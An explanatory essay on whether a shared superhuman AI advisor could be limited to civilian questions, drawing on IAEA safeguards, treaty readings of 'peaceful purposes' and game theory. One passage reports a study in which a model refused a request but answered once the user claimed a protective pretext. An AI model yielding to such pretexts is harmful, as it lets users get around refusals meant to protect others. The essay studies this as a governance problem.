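# Can a shared superhuman AI advisor be limited to civilian questions?

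## A shared question-answering AI and the rule it would need

A shared advisor would be an AI system that answers questions better than human experts in most fields and is jointly controlled by several states, each of which may consult it. No group of states has built one, but researchers have proposed several international AI projects that would lead to something close to it. Such a project could include governments that also prepare for war against one another, and each of them would want some limit on what the others may ask. Nuclear law offers a model, since states have for decades shared reactors, fuel and training on condition that recipients use them only for peaceful purposes. A civilian-only rule would apply the same condition to advice, so members could ask the shared advisor only non-military questions.

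A civilian-only rule is easy to state but may be impossible to define, because a good answer about economic growth, materials or bargaining makes a country richer, better equipped or harder to outmanoeuvre, which all matter in a war or the threat of one. Whether anyone can write a rule that works despite this depends on the kind of rule they try and how much they demand of a definition.

### Oracles and the people who consult them

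In writing on AI, an oracle is a system that only answers questions. *Thinking inside the box* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, defines it as an AI that can act on the world only through its answers. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) compares the oracle with two other designs, the genie and the sovereign, and the reading-group notes *Superintelligence 15* summarise the comparison. A genie carries out a command and then waits for the next one, while a sovereign pursues long-term aims without waiting for commands. Under this classification, a pocket calculator is already an oracle, superhuman in one narrow field. The oracle design appeals to people who worry about losing control of a powerful machine, because they can isolate it and still use its answers.

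Limiting an AI to answering questions does not limit what its users do with the answers. A government could ask it for the plans, budget and order of work for a missile-defence network, then have its own engineers build it. Bostrom holds that the three designs are more or less interchangeable, and that people could misuse an oracle even if it worked exactly as intended. Strategists call the extreme case a decisive strategic advantage, which *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes as a military lead big enough to let a nation in effect take over the world. The paper advises against seeking one. It also leaves open whether the winner would need force, and lists "super-persuasion" as a possible substitute for physical attacks and cyberattacks. If persuasion could replace force, a rule that kept only weapons questions from the shared advisor would leave open one of the main routes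 to such an advantage.

People disagreed early on about who should get to ask the questions. In the mailing-list exchange *Re: Passive AI*, one participant called Bostrom's idea of opening an oracle to the public, or at least to experts, "hopelessly naive", arguing that some fool would soon ask it how to build a more dangerous AI for personal ends. The reply conceded that there were several ways to decide who may choose the questions, and that it might be hard to ensure the best one was adopted.

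Commercial models already raise the problem on a small scale. People ask them questions about medicine, law, engineering and mathematics every day, and developers train them to refuse some questions. In *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 for ways to make a coworker unhappy, and it declined. When a second prompt said that the user suspected a coworker of planning this and wanted to be prepared, the model listed the patterns to expect, with examples of each. Someone who wants to make a coworker unhappy can therefore get the list by claiming to need it for protection. A foreign ministry has staff who are practiced at drafting, so it could presumably write convincing pretexts of this kind.

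### Three proposals for joint control

MAGIC, the Multinational AGI Consortium, is the most centralised of the proposals. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do nearly all the economically useful work people can.) Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose giving a single, very secure facility a monopoly on advanced AI. Member states would ban all other training runs above a set amount of computing power. They imagine the United States and China as its possible champions. They expect its first products to be scientific breakthroughs, in medicine for instance, which the consortium could share with every member because sharing information costs almost nothing.

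"Intelsat for AGI" is named after Intelsat, the organisation that the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to own and run a global system of communications satellites. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) tentatively proposes a version with nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52% of the votes. Major decisions would need two-thirds of all votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders. Members would stop training frontier models (the most capable ones) for AI research outside the project. Other countries, including China, could join later.

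An "IAEA for AI" would inspect other people's AI projects without needing to build anything itself. The International Atomic Energy Agency promotes civil nuclear power and checks that states do not divert it to weapons. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a counterpart that would set safety standards, monitor companies and data centres, and spread access to the benefits. Critics object that software, unlike uranium, is intangible. Belfield replies that training a frontier model takes enormous, visible quantities of chips and electricity, but allows that the objection may hold for the finished model. It surely holds for a single answer, because an official can memorise it.

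None of these schemes is purely a shared advisor, but the first two would leave their members without a comparable system of their own, which raises the stakes of any limit on use. Under an AI monopoly, a general staff could not get advice of the same quality elsewhere, so it would have a strong reason to pass off its military questions as civilian ones. By contrast, Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) notes that Intelsat's satellite business was mainly commercial and that armed forces set up separate systems.

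### The wording in the IAEA Statute

The Statute of the IAEA, the agency's founding treaty, is the model for a civilian-only rule. Article II requires the agency to enlarge the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity, and to ensure, so far as it is able, that its assistance "is not used in such a way as to further any military purpose". Article III repeats the phrase and applies it to services and information as well as to nuclear material and equipment, so the drafters already had something like advice in mind. Under Article XI, a member that wants help with a project has to explain the project's purpose and extent, the agency may send qualified people to examine the project, and the Board of Governors considers the request.

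A shared advisor could have a similar procedure, in which a member submits its question with a statement of what the answer is for, and a board approves or refuses it. But the phrase in Article II leaves unclear what the board should judge. "Purpose" suggests that the user's intention matters, while "used in such a way as to further" suggests that the effect does. If a transport ministry sincerely wants better batteries for its buses, and five years later the navy puts the same cells in submarines, the ministry's question passes a test of intention but fails a test of effect. The IAEA could largely avoid choosing between these tests because its inspectors count nuclear material.

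*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear case. A common objection is that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, whereas AI has uses across the economy. Hatz answers that the comparison can be useful even where it breaks down, since finding out why a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI teaches us something. That seems right, and the difference between the two technologies matters a good deal here, because a state can put a kilogram of enriched uranium into either a reactor or a bomb, but it can use an answer about materials for both and still have it afterwards.

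### What a definition has to do

To count as definable, the rule "civilian questions only" has to pass four tests, because writing those words into a treaty is not enough to define it.

A rule is definable if someone who knows it can read a question and say whether the question is permitted, without making up new policy.

The rule must also lead officials in two hostile states, working separately, to classify the same question the same way, even when the result hurts their own side. Otherwise, every hard case would be put to a vote, and the strongest bloc would decide what "civilian" means. In Forethought's scheme, the United States could decide such votes alone unless the members classed them as major decisions.

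The rule would also need to be checkable when a question is asked. The members have to judge the question from what they know at that moment, which is its wording, who is asking and the stated reason. They can't take back an answer once it is given, whereas nuclear inspectors can return a year later and measure again.

Mattsson and colleagues model a contest between a defender and an attacker in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Let A be the table of the defender's payoffs, and let p and q be the probabilities with which the defender and attacker choose their moves. The defender then receives pᵀAq on average. She wants the p that maximizes her worst-case average payoff, and the attacker wants the q that minimizes her best-case average payoff. In large games, both sides may lack the computing power to find their best strategies. An AI can help, but it cannot tell the two sides apart,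 so both see the same advice.

If the advice is always good enough for the defender to work out her best p, an attacker who computes at least as well as she does can work it out too. In almost all such games, he can then easily find his own best strategy. He notes which of his moves do best against p, then solves a set of linear equations for the mix of those moves that leaves her indifferent among the ones she uses. So advice that fully helps the defender in every such game also gives the attacker all he needs in every one.

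The theorem covers pure conflicts and public advice. A shared advisor would differ from the model because it would at least know which state was asking. This is of limited help, since every state is both defender and attacker, and knowing the state does not reveal which of its ministries will use the answer. However, Mattsson and colleagues also construct contests in which telling both sides part of the truth helps the defender and not the attacker, while telling them everything does not have this effect.

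Another example bears on whether members should see each other's answers. Two players each search one of two places for a treasure. If only one picks the right place, that player takes all of it; if both are right or both are wrong, each gets half. Without advice, each player expects half the treasure. A player who alone learns the location expects three-quarters, but if both learn it, each gets half. Sending every answer to every member would therefore remove the advantage of asking some purely competitive questions, while a question about vaccines would be as useful to ask as before.

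The last test is whether the rule fits its aim, which means blocking what its makers wanted to block and letting most useful questions through. A rule can easily pass the other three tests while failing this one. For example, a ban on all questions, or on questions that contain the word "warhead", is clear, uncontroversial in its application and simple to check.

A civilian-only rule does not need a sharp line between civilian and military questions. A vague line still leaves clear cases on both sides, and institutions routinely handle the doubtful ones by appointing a judge or agreeing to refuse whenever in doubt. The more serious possibility is that there is no line at all. That would be so if the questions that look most plainly civilian turned out to give about as much military advantage as the suspect ones, or if the verdict on the same question changed with facts that no one can check.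 A judge could not fix this, because the judge would have no basis for deciding either. Much of the disagreement over the rule is about whether the members would face a vague line or none.

### Six questions and five kinds of rule

Six questions make the tests concrete.

| | What the member asks | Why it is easy or hard |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 | How to improve a nuclear warhead | Easy: the subject is a weapon, and no civilian use is at stake. |
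| Q2 | How to make a cheaper, denser battery | Hard: the same cells can drive a bus, a drone or a submarine. |
| Q3 | Which policies would most raise national growth | Hard: it touches nothing military, yet growth pays for armed forces. |
| Q4 | The lowest offer another member would accept in a trade negotiation | Hard: it involves no weapon, but the answer works directly against a fellow member. |
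| Q5 | A faster way to factor large numbers | Hard: it is pure mathematics, and widely used encryption is safe only while factoring stays slow. |
| Q6 | How to vaccinate a population quickly against a new influenza strain | Fairly easy: it saves lives, though a state that can protect its people fast has less to fear from germ warfare, including its own. |

A civilian-only rule has to block Q1, and it has to allow Q6 because few governments would join a project that refused to answer it. Q2 through Q5 are the main test of a proposed rule.

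Drafters could try to sort these questions with five kinds of rule. A quantity rule counts a scarce material and reports what is missing, regardless of its intended use. A purpose rule permits or forbids something according to what the user intends to do with it. A list rule names the controlled items or subjects. An asker rule depends on who asks, who will use the answer or who pays for the work. A consequence rule depends on the answer's probable effects, whatever the asker intended.

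## The meaning of "peaceful purposes" in the space, Antarctic and sea treaties

The phrase "peaceful purposes" also appears in the treaties that govern Antarctica, outer space and the sea. None of them defines it, and governments have read it in two ways.

Under the non-military reading, an activity is peaceful only if it has no military character, which rules out even defensive preparations. Under the non-aggressive reading, an activity is peaceful unless it involves a threat or use of force that the Charter of the United Nations forbids. The Charter allows self-defence, so this reading permits nearly everything that armed forces do in peacetime. For example, the non-military reading forbids a satellite that watches for missile launches because it belongs to a military system, while the non-aggressive reading allows it because it attacks nobody.

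Lawyers also call the readings "broad" and "narrow", but they disagree about which is which. The space lawyer Sarah Madden, quoted in Parsonson's *Europe in Space*, calls the non-military reading narrow because it permits less. Marcos and Cavalcanti de Mello Filho, in *Peaceful Purposes Reservation in the Law of the Sea Convention*, call the non-aggressive reading narrow because it prohibits less.

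### What the texts permit

The Antarctic Treaty, signed in 1959 and in force since 23 June 1961, is the strictest of the three. Article I reserves the continent for peaceful purposes only and prohibits "any measures of a military nature", with a non-exhaustive list of examples that includes bases and fortifications, manoeuvres and weapons tests. The article therefore treats "peaceful" as meaning "non-military". However, a second paragraph allows military personnel and equipment "for scientific research or for any other peaceful purpose". An air force can therefore fly scientists to the South Pole, because the flight's purpose determines whether it is allowed, regardless of who owns the aircraft.

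The drafters of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 borrowed much of this language but applied it to fewer places. Under Article IV, states must use the Moon and other celestial bodies exclusively for peaceful purposes, and may not build bases, test weapons or hold manoeuvres there. Military personnel may again take part in research. In Earth orbit, the article prohibits only nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction. SSI's *SPS International Agreements*, a 1978 study, noted that the duty of peaceful use covers celestial bodies and presumably leaves out Earth orbit and space in general. Both superpowers already had satellites in orbit when the treaty was drafted, but nobody had yet set foot on the Moon or any other celestial body, where the stricter rule applied.

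The 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea has the shortest clause. Article 88 reads in full: "The high seas shall be reserved for peaceful purposes." Article 58 extends this to exclusive economic zones, where the coastal state controls the resources up to 200 nautical miles from its coast. Article 240 requires marine scientific research to be exclusively for peaceful purposes. Article 301, headed "Peaceful uses of the seas", repeats the UN Charter's ban on the threat or use of force.

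In the law of the sea, an activity can be both military and peaceful. If "peaceful" in Article 88 meant "non-military", every naval patrol on the high seas would breach it, but navies patrol there, and *Military Activities*, a chapter on the law of the sea, recognises a right of all states to conduct military activities there. It adds that states doing so in economic zones must keep to a peaceful purpose and have due regard for the rights of others. Marcos and Cavalcanti de Mello Filho find that attempts to read a wider prohibition into the clauses on the high seas and the deep seabed "do not seem to prosper".

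If "peaceful" means only "non-aggressive", states can easily comply with Article 88, but the clause adds little to their existing obligations. A state could hardly break it without also breaking the UN Charter. Members sharing an advisor would likewise gain little from a promise to ask only non-aggressive questions, since they have already promised not to attack one another.

### How spy satellites settled the question in orbit

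The United States at first seemed to take the stricter position. On 10 October 1957, less than a week after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, Henry Cabot Lodge, the American representative at the United Nations, proposed that states use space exclusively for peaceful purposes. *The "Peaceful Use" of Outer Space?* (Grunert, 2021) describes this as an offer of complete demilitarisation.

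Within a year the United States and the Soviet Union were quarrelling about how to discuss the peaceful use of space. According to *Peaceful Uses of Outer Space*, the United States wanted to affirm peaceful use as a common aim and leave out disarmament. It also wanted a committee with broad geographical membership, while the Soviet Union wanted equal numbers from East and West. The General Assembly set up a temporary committee of 18 members, and the three from the Soviet bloc refused to take part.

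Meanwhile, the United States was developing satellites to photograph Soviet territory, which a rule against military uses of space would have outlawed. *Surveillance from Space*, a Cold War analysis in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes both sides' arguments. The United States argued that the free world had to know about warlike preparations inside a closed society, and that watching for them was defensive and therefore lawful under the Charter. The Soviet Union replied that it would never start a war, so a system for watching it could only serve to prepare an attack and was itself aggressive.

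Both governments were now arguing about aggression, but they reached opposite conclusions about the same satellite because each assumed its own conduct was innocent. This is a serious defect in a rule meant for rivals. Nearly every state describes its own forces as defensive, so two hostile governments will agree on very few hard cases if the test is whether something is aggressive.

The dispute faded in the early 1960s, once the Soviet Union had its own reconnaissance satellites, because each side could tolerate being photographed if it could take photographs too. The two sides also agreed on a narrower restriction, a ban on weapons of mass destruction in orbit. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Reconsidering the Rules for Space Security* traces this ban to a 1963 agreement that the Kennedy administration arranged because it feared the political effect of Soviet nuclear weapons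 permanently overhead. President Johnson then wanted a treaty to establish that space, unlike airspace, was open to every state without anyone's permission, a principle that protected spy satellites as well as others.

The United States, China and India now openly interpret "peaceful purposes" in space as "non-aggressive" purposes, and Russia accepts this interpretation in practice. American negotiators also pressed for it in international bodies that their country helped to found, including Intelsat, the satellite organisation that Forethought uses as a model for an AI project.

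### The European Space Agency's new reading of an old clause

The members of the European Space Agency (ESA) switched from one reading of "peaceful purposes" to the other without changing the wording of their convention. Article II of the 1975 ESA Convention commits the agency to promoting cooperation in space research and technology "for exclusively peaceful purposes". According to Breaking Defense's *ESA leaders greenlight $1.6 billion for new 'non-aggressive' space security initiative* (2025), the agency presented itself for its first 50 years as purely civil and disavowed any connection with defence.

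ESA was less strict in practice. In a 2002 article that SpaceNews republished, Jean-Pol Poncelet, then ESA's director of strategy, argued that "peaceful purposes" no longer meant what the founders had intended during the Cold War and now "basically comes down to 'non-aggressive'". He noted that no member state had seen a conflict with ESA's principles when Europe's Ariane rockets launched military satellites, and that ESA had even tested one of them, the intelligence satellite Helios, at its technical centre. When asked whether ESA should amend the convention, he said "Certainly not", because the important thing was that everyone interpreted it the same way. In the same article, though, ESA's director general promised that the agency would not start military programmes.

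The European Parliament had made a smaller concession to military use that January. CORDIS's *MEPs call for peaceful application of EU space strategy* reports its resolution that the EU's space activities should be for peaceful purposes only, but could include military applications for peacekeeping.

ESA went much further in 2025, when its council passed an enabling resolution in June for the European Resilience from Space programme, which uses satellites for security as well as civil purposes. In October the director general, Josef Aschbacher, said that the convention needed no change because "the wording 'peaceful purposes' is really interpreted for defence". As his best proof, he cited governments' request that he propose a programme, in remarks reproduced in Space4Peace's *European Space Agency launches into defence with military satellite plan*. Governments approved the programme in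 Bremen in November, and ESA (2025) announced a mandate for "non-aggressive defence purposes", which it called a historic change. Breaking Defense reports a spending plan of €1.35 billion over three years. In January 2026 the agency created a directorate to serve its members' "security and defence priorities", according to ESA's *Laurent Jaffart appointed Director of Resilience, Navigation and Connectivity* (2026).

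ESA told Parsonson that it and its members had "consistently" read Article II as prohibiting only aggressive activities. That is hard to reconcile with Poncelet's remark that the meaning had changed. ESA's reading is probably still legally sound, because treaty law gives weight to the parties' later conduct and agreements. Klimburg-Witjes is more critical and argues that ESA has so much leeway to support its members' military activities because "peaceful" is vague.

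ESA's members could reinterpret "peaceful purposes" together because most of them are allies who feared the same country. If a shared advisor's members included rivals, the minority would see a majority's reinterpretation of "civilian" as breaking the rule. But rivals can also come to accept a looser reading when each wants to do what the rule forbids, as the superpowers did over satellites. This seems the likelier danger, because every defence ministry would have some use for a superhuman advisor.

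### Antennas in Antarctica and survey ships at sea

The non-military reading still governs Antarctica, where the main dispute today is about satellite dishes. China opened Qinling, its fifth Antarctic station, on an island in the Ross Sea on 7 February 2024 (CSIS, *Antarctic Monitoring Tools in Action*). *China Makes Progress on Its Fifth Antarctic Research Station* (Funaiole) noted plans to equip it with antennas that could serve both civilian research and military and intelligence purposes. The Soufan Center (2026) repeats an estimate that the station may be able to intercept signals from Australia and New Zealand and collect flight data from rockets they launch.

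China presents the same facilities as civilian. In October 2026, Xinhua's *China's satellite internet links Arctic, Antarctica, Qinghai-Tibet Plateau for first time* (2026) described a test in which Qinling joined a video call with an icebreaker in the Arctic, a river station in Tibet and an office in Qingdao. The icebreaker's crew also used the satellite service to consult doctors at home. An expedition would ordinarily want such a service, but a reliable link from the polar regions is also useful to armed forces. OSW's *Krill, space and the race for the seventh continent* (2026) describes China's Antarctic research facilities as important to its rivalry with the United States in space.

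In January 2026, American officials inspected several countries' Antarctic stations, including China's Zhongshan. The newsletter China Decoded reported that it was the first such inspection in six years. Alexander Gray, a former White House official, told the newsletter that the administration believed China had undeclared military personnel in Antarctica, but he gave no evidence. Even if the administration is right, their presence would not in itself breach Article I of the Antarctic Treaty, which allows soldiers to do research, although the treaty requires states to declare them. Similarly, inspectors can photograph an antenna, but its legality depends on which signals it collects and who in Beijing reads them.

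In 2025 Russia made a similar complaint about Norway, accusing it of ignoring the demilitarisation clause in the treaty on Svalbard, an Arctic archipelago. Russia named the SvalSat ground station among its "dual-purpose facilities". War on the Rocks compares this with a 2024 Pentagon report, which described Chinese stations in Antarctica as "ostensibly used for legitimate scientific research". Both Russia and the Pentagon infer the purpose of a facility from what its equipment could do.

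At sea, states disagree about ships that map the seabed. A foreign state needs the coastal state's consent to do marine scientific research in the coastal state's exclusive economic zone. The United States holds that a military survey is a different activity and needs no consent, even if it uses the same instruments. China rejects this, and in 2009 Chinese vessels obstructed the *Impeccable*, an American naval surveillance ship, in the South China Sea.

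More recently, Chinese research ships have drawn suspicion. In March 2025 the *Tan Suo Yi Hao* sailed past southern Australia after a joint expedition with scientists from New Zealand. Australian commentators suspected it of gathering data useful for submarine warfare, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said he would prefer it not to be there. Submarine navigators and geologists can use the same depth charts, so the measurements alone could not establish whether the commentators were right.

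The dispute also shows how much the choice of label depends on its consequences. The American navy has a reason to call its surveys military, because this frees them from the need for consent, while a research institute has every reason to call its surveys science. Under a civilian-only rule, all members would have the same incentive and would call every question civilian.

### Why the Antarctic rule held better

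No state has openly built a fortress or tested a weapon in Antarctica since the Antarctic Treaty came into force, whereas armed forces use orbit every day. The wording partly explains this difference, since Article I of the Antarctic Treaty covers the whole continent, while the peaceful-purposes rule in Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty leaves out orbit. But the wording doesn't explain why many of the same governments, negotiating both treaties within a decade, accepted the strict rule for Antarctica and avoided it for orbit. The Moon doesn't help much to answer this, because although the strict wording has survived there too, nobody has yet been in a position to build a base.

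Antarctic activities are mostly visible, because runways and barracks are hard to hide and states announce many of their plans. For example, *China plans new 'blue ice' runway in Antarctica* (Heath, 2026) cites an environmental evaluation for a planned Chinese runway with a capacity of up to eight flights a year, carrying 30 passengers and 15 tonnes of cargo.

The treaty also lets parties inspect each other's stations, but this has not always worked. In 2018 a Norwegian team could not inspect the runways at Russia's Novolazarevskaya base because the way was blocked, an incident that GMF's *Polar Apposites* calls infamous.

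Antarctica's low military value probably mattered most. The Lowy Institute's *What are China's long-term Antarctic ambitions?* argues that remoteness and an extreme climate limit what China's forces could do there, at least with existing technology. States had little interest in the military uses they gave up. Satellite antennas fit this explanation well, because they have more military value, their military use is the hardest to see, and accusations have centred on them. The Lowy Institute's *China's space technology advances, Antarctica's relevance may be frozen out* suggests that newer space systems may make the continent less important for ground stations. If so, the dispute may fade without any agreement on which antennas count as peaceful.

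Questions to a shared advisor would meet these conditions only in part. A board could read each question in full and would learn more from it than an inspector learns from looking at a dish, but it could not see how a ministry used the answer. Members could open their records to one another, but a government's questions would reveal its weaknesses and plans. Checking how an answer was used would also mean following it through offices and laboratories for years. The questions could not meet the condition of low military value at all, because members would want the advisor for being better than their experts in most fields.

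### The two readings applied to questions

The readings differ on the battery (Q2) and the vaccination campaign (Q6) when armed forces are involved. They agree on the trade negotiation (Q4), but the opposing member in that negotiation would not like the result.

| | Non-military reading | Non-aggressive reading |
|---|---|---|
| Q2: a better battery | Yes for buses, no for submarines | Yes for both, unless the submarines are for an attack |
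| Q4: another member's lowest offer | Yes | Yes, if "aggressive" means armed force |
| Q6: rapid vaccination | Yes for the public, doubtful for troops | Yes, unless it prepares a germ attack |

If a navy asked Q2 for its submarines, the board would clearly refuse under the non-military reading but allow the question under the non-aggressive reading, because submarines can defend a coast. But the navy could have the transport ministry ask instead, and the board would then see an innocent question about buses. An exception for military staff, like the one in the Antarctic Treaty, would make this problem worse, because a naval engineer could truthfully say that the battery was for a research ship and later reuse the design for submarines.

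Q6 is hardest to classify when an army medical service asks it in order to vaccinate soldiers. Healthy soldiers fight better, so a strict non-military rule would exclude the question, even though the same campaign would protect the families and towns around the barracks. The Antarctic exception might allow it if the board accepted disease control as a peaceful purpose. The non-aggressive reading would exclude it only if a state were vaccinating its people before releasing the virus, and the state would be unlikely to disclose that plan in its application.

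Q4 passes both readings because nobody is threatening force. But Madden explains the non-aggressive reading as "not aggressive or hostile", and a member might well call it hostile if another member extracted its negotiating limits from a machine they both partly own. Banning questions that are hostile in this wider sense, however, would rule out most questions about competitors, including what price a foreign buyer would pay for wheat.

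The non-aggressive reading fails even on the easiest question, Q1, in which a nuclear-armed state asks how to improve a warhead. The state will explain that its warheads deter attack, and under this reading deterrence can count as defence. To block Q1, the drafters would have to add a separate prohibition, such as the narrower one on explosive devices in nuclear treaties. The non-military reading blocks Q1 whatever the state says about deterrence.

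## Counting nuclear material instead of judging purpose

The IAEA also started with a broad phrase about military purposes, but within about ten years its inspectors had the narrower job of checking whether any nuclear material was missing. The members of a shared advisor would have good reason to copy this quantity rule, because rival governments can accept a measurement more easily than an opinion about their intentions. To copy it, the members would have to find something about advice that they could count.

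### From "any military purpose" to "purposes unknown"

In *The Agency's Safeguards* (1961), the IAEA defined diversion as a state's use of supplied materials, facilities or equipment "so as to further any military purpose", or in breach of another condition of its agreement. The agency's staff had to examine each reactor's design and determine, as far as they could, whether it would further any military purpose. But the same research reactor can make isotopes for hospitals and plutonium for a bomb, so staff would often be unable to tell from the design.

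The 1961 definition of "diversion" already excluded advice, because it left out the services and information that the Statute covers. A state that used the agency's training or reports for weapons work might have broken its promises, but it would not have "diverted" anything.

The agency's next set of rules, in 1965, did not use the word "diversion", as Carlson recounts in *IAEA safeguards* (2022). The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 brought the word back with a narrower meaning. It requires states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear activities, to prevent diversion to nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosives. It does not ban other military uses, such as submarine reactors.

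A committee open to every IAEA member then spent about a year negotiating a model safeguards agreement, known as INFCIRC/153 and usually dated to 1972. Under paragraph 28, inspectors should detect in good time the diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material to explosives "or for purposes unknown". According to Soldier of the Pen's blog post *For purposes unknown*, written by former colleagues of Myron Kratzer, he had a leading part in drafting the agreement and pushed for those last words.

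Suppose ten kilograms of plutonium disappear from a store. Without Kratzer's words, the agency would have to show that the plutonium went into a bomb. The state could reply that a laboratory had used it up, and inspectors would then have to find the weapons workshop. With his words, they can report that the plutonium is missing. The IAEA (1985) called the phrase "very important" in practice because it frees the agency from having to find out how a state used the missing material. Inspectors do not have to find the material either, as Rosenthal, Fishbone and colleagues explain in *Deterring Nuclear Proliferation* (2019), a textbook on safeguards. Under paragraph 19 of the model agreement, the agency can even report a state because it cannot verify that there has been no diversion, for instance when guards turn its inspectors away.

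Intention matters again later, when the inspectors' report goes to the Board of Governors and governments decide what to make of it. Carlson argues that the board cannot treat every unexplained loss as diversion. It needs enough evidence to find diversion more likely than not, and if the state offers a reasonable explanation, the agency has to investigate it seriously. Even so, under this wording the state must account for its plutonium, whereas previously the agency would have had to explain the state's motives.

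Carlson also notes that the agency has reported six states for non-compliance, from Iraq in 1991 to Syria in 2011, although its members have never agreed on definitions of "diversion" and "non-compliance". He considers the lack of agreed definitions a weakness, and it probably is one for the board. But the agency's record suggests that a rule with a vague central term can work for decades if the people who apply it every day work with numbers.

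### How the accounts work

Nuclear accounting depends on the conservation of matter. If nobody creates or destroys plutonium inside a room, the amount there can change only when someone carries some in or out.

The operator of a nuclear plant divides it into "material balance areas", such as a storage vault or a processing hall. Staff measure everything that enters or leaves each area, and from time to time they measure everything inside it. They then calculate:

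material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a vault starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships 30 kg, it should end the year with 110 kg. If the staff find only 109.5 kg, half a kilogram is unaccounted for. The state sends these figures to the IAEA, whose inspectors check them against the plant's records and their own measurements. In a reactor, where uranium turns into plutonium and other elements, the staff also have to add what the reactor made and subtract what it consumed.

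The result is rarely zero in a plant that handles powders and liquids, because measurements are never exact and some material sticks to pipes and tanks. Inspectors must therefore decide whether a gap is large enough to worry about. They must also allow for the possibility that the state has falsified its records or disguised a theft.

Rosenthal and colleagues illustrate this with a store of forty cans, each holding about 2 kg of plutonium. The state empties four cans and takes about 0.1 kg from each of the others, which gives it nearly 12 kg. An inspector who counts the cans still finds forty. If she picks eighteen at random, she has about a 90% chance of including at least one empty can, and she will notice when she lifts it. The state could refill the empty cans with 2 kg of another substance, but then a portable neutron detector would show that they contained no plutonium. To discover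 the small thefts from the other 36 cans, she would need very accurate neutron measurements or laboratory samples, but none of these checks would require her to ask what the plutonium was for.

### How much is a significant quantity?

The IAEA uses the term "significant quantity" for the smallest amount of nuclear material it plans to detect. This is roughly the amount from which someone could possibly make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture. For plutonium, it is 8 kg. For highly enriched uranium, in which at least a fifth of the atoms are the fissile kind, uranium-235, it is 25 kg of uranium-235. If the plutonium or highly enriched uranium has not been in a reactor, the agency aims to notice the loss of a significant quantity within a month.

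INFCIRC/153 contains none of these numbers. An advisory group of technical experts proposed them in 1977 as provisional guidelines, and governments had meanwhile adopted a policy of trying to detect enough material for a state's first bomb. Cochran (2005) argues in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* that the quantities are about eight times too high, because a skilled designer needs much less material. If he is right, a state could take enough for a bomb without reaching the threshold. But the threshold would still be clear, so officials in two hostile states could read the same accounts and agree on whether a plant had crossed it.

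### A plant too large for its accounts

The accounts work worst at big reprocessing plants, which dissolve used reactor fuel and separate the plutonium from it. Japan designed its Rokkasho plant to handle roughly 8,000 kg of plutonium a year. Suppose for simplicity that a year's measurement errors at a plant of that size have a combined standard error of 1% of the total. The standard error would then be 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

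The agency has to choose how large a gap will set off an alarm. To limit false alarms to 5% of years, it must set the threshold at 1.645 standard errors, or about 132 kg. If the state steals 8 kg in a year, the chance of an alarm rises only from 5% to about 6%. For a 95% chance of an alarm, the state would have to steal about 263 kg, or 33 significant quantities, which is another 1.645 standard errors above the threshold. Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology got 246 kg from a similar calculation for Rokkasho in 1990, according to *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman, 2005).

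Lyman describes several plants where large gaps appeared. At a fuel factory in Tokai, Japan, about 69 kg of plutonium was unaccounted for by 1994. The operator thought the plutonium was stuck inside the sealed boxes where staff handled the powder, but at first refused to cut them open. After the gap became public, the operator spent $100 million cleaning out the old boxes and installing new ones, and in November 1996 it announced that less than 10 kg remained unexplained.

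A pipe at the Thorp plant in Britain leaked liquid containing about 190 kg of plutonium. Several safety instruments were faulty, and the plant's nuclear accountants were the first to notice a problem, in March 2005, about eight months after the leak began. They could see a loss before anyone knew whether the cause was theft, an error or a broken pipe, which is how a quantity rule should work. But a delay of eight months is too long if the aim is to catch a theft within one month.

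Defenders of safeguards reply that inspectors supplement the accounts with containment and surveillance, by sealing containers and watching stores and exits with cameras and radiation sensors. At Rokkasho, according to Rosenthal and colleagues, inspectors are to be on site continuously and have their own laboratory there. During construction, they had to check for hidden outlets in a plant with 1,700 km of pipes. Sensors follow the liquid from tank to tank, and the agency can draw up a material balance for parts of the plant every five to fifteen days.

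Shorter balance periods make a sudden theft much easier to detect. In ten days, the plant in the example would handle about 220 kg, and 1% of that is 2.2 kg, so a loss of 8 kg would stand out if staff could measure the stock inside the machinery well enough. But a thief who took 22 grams a day would still have 8 kg after a year, without any single balance looking odd. Inspectors depend on the walls, seals and sensors between the plutonium and the outside to stop him.

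These measures can also fail, since cameras lose power and a skilled thief may copy a seal. Rosenthal and colleagues report that nobody has detected a meaningful diversion of declared material under NPT safeguards, and that states seeking weapons have generally worked at secret sites. That record would not include undetected diversions. Still, secret plants are expensive, and governments would have had less reason to build them if they had thought it was easy to take material from declared plants.

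Iran is currently a hard test of this method. It has not let inspectors into the nuclear sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025, the Associated Press reports in *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). By the IAEA's figures, Iran has 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%, which inspectors would normally verify every month. This contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Iran also declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan in 2025 but has never let the agency inspect it, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The agency does not know exactly where the plant is.

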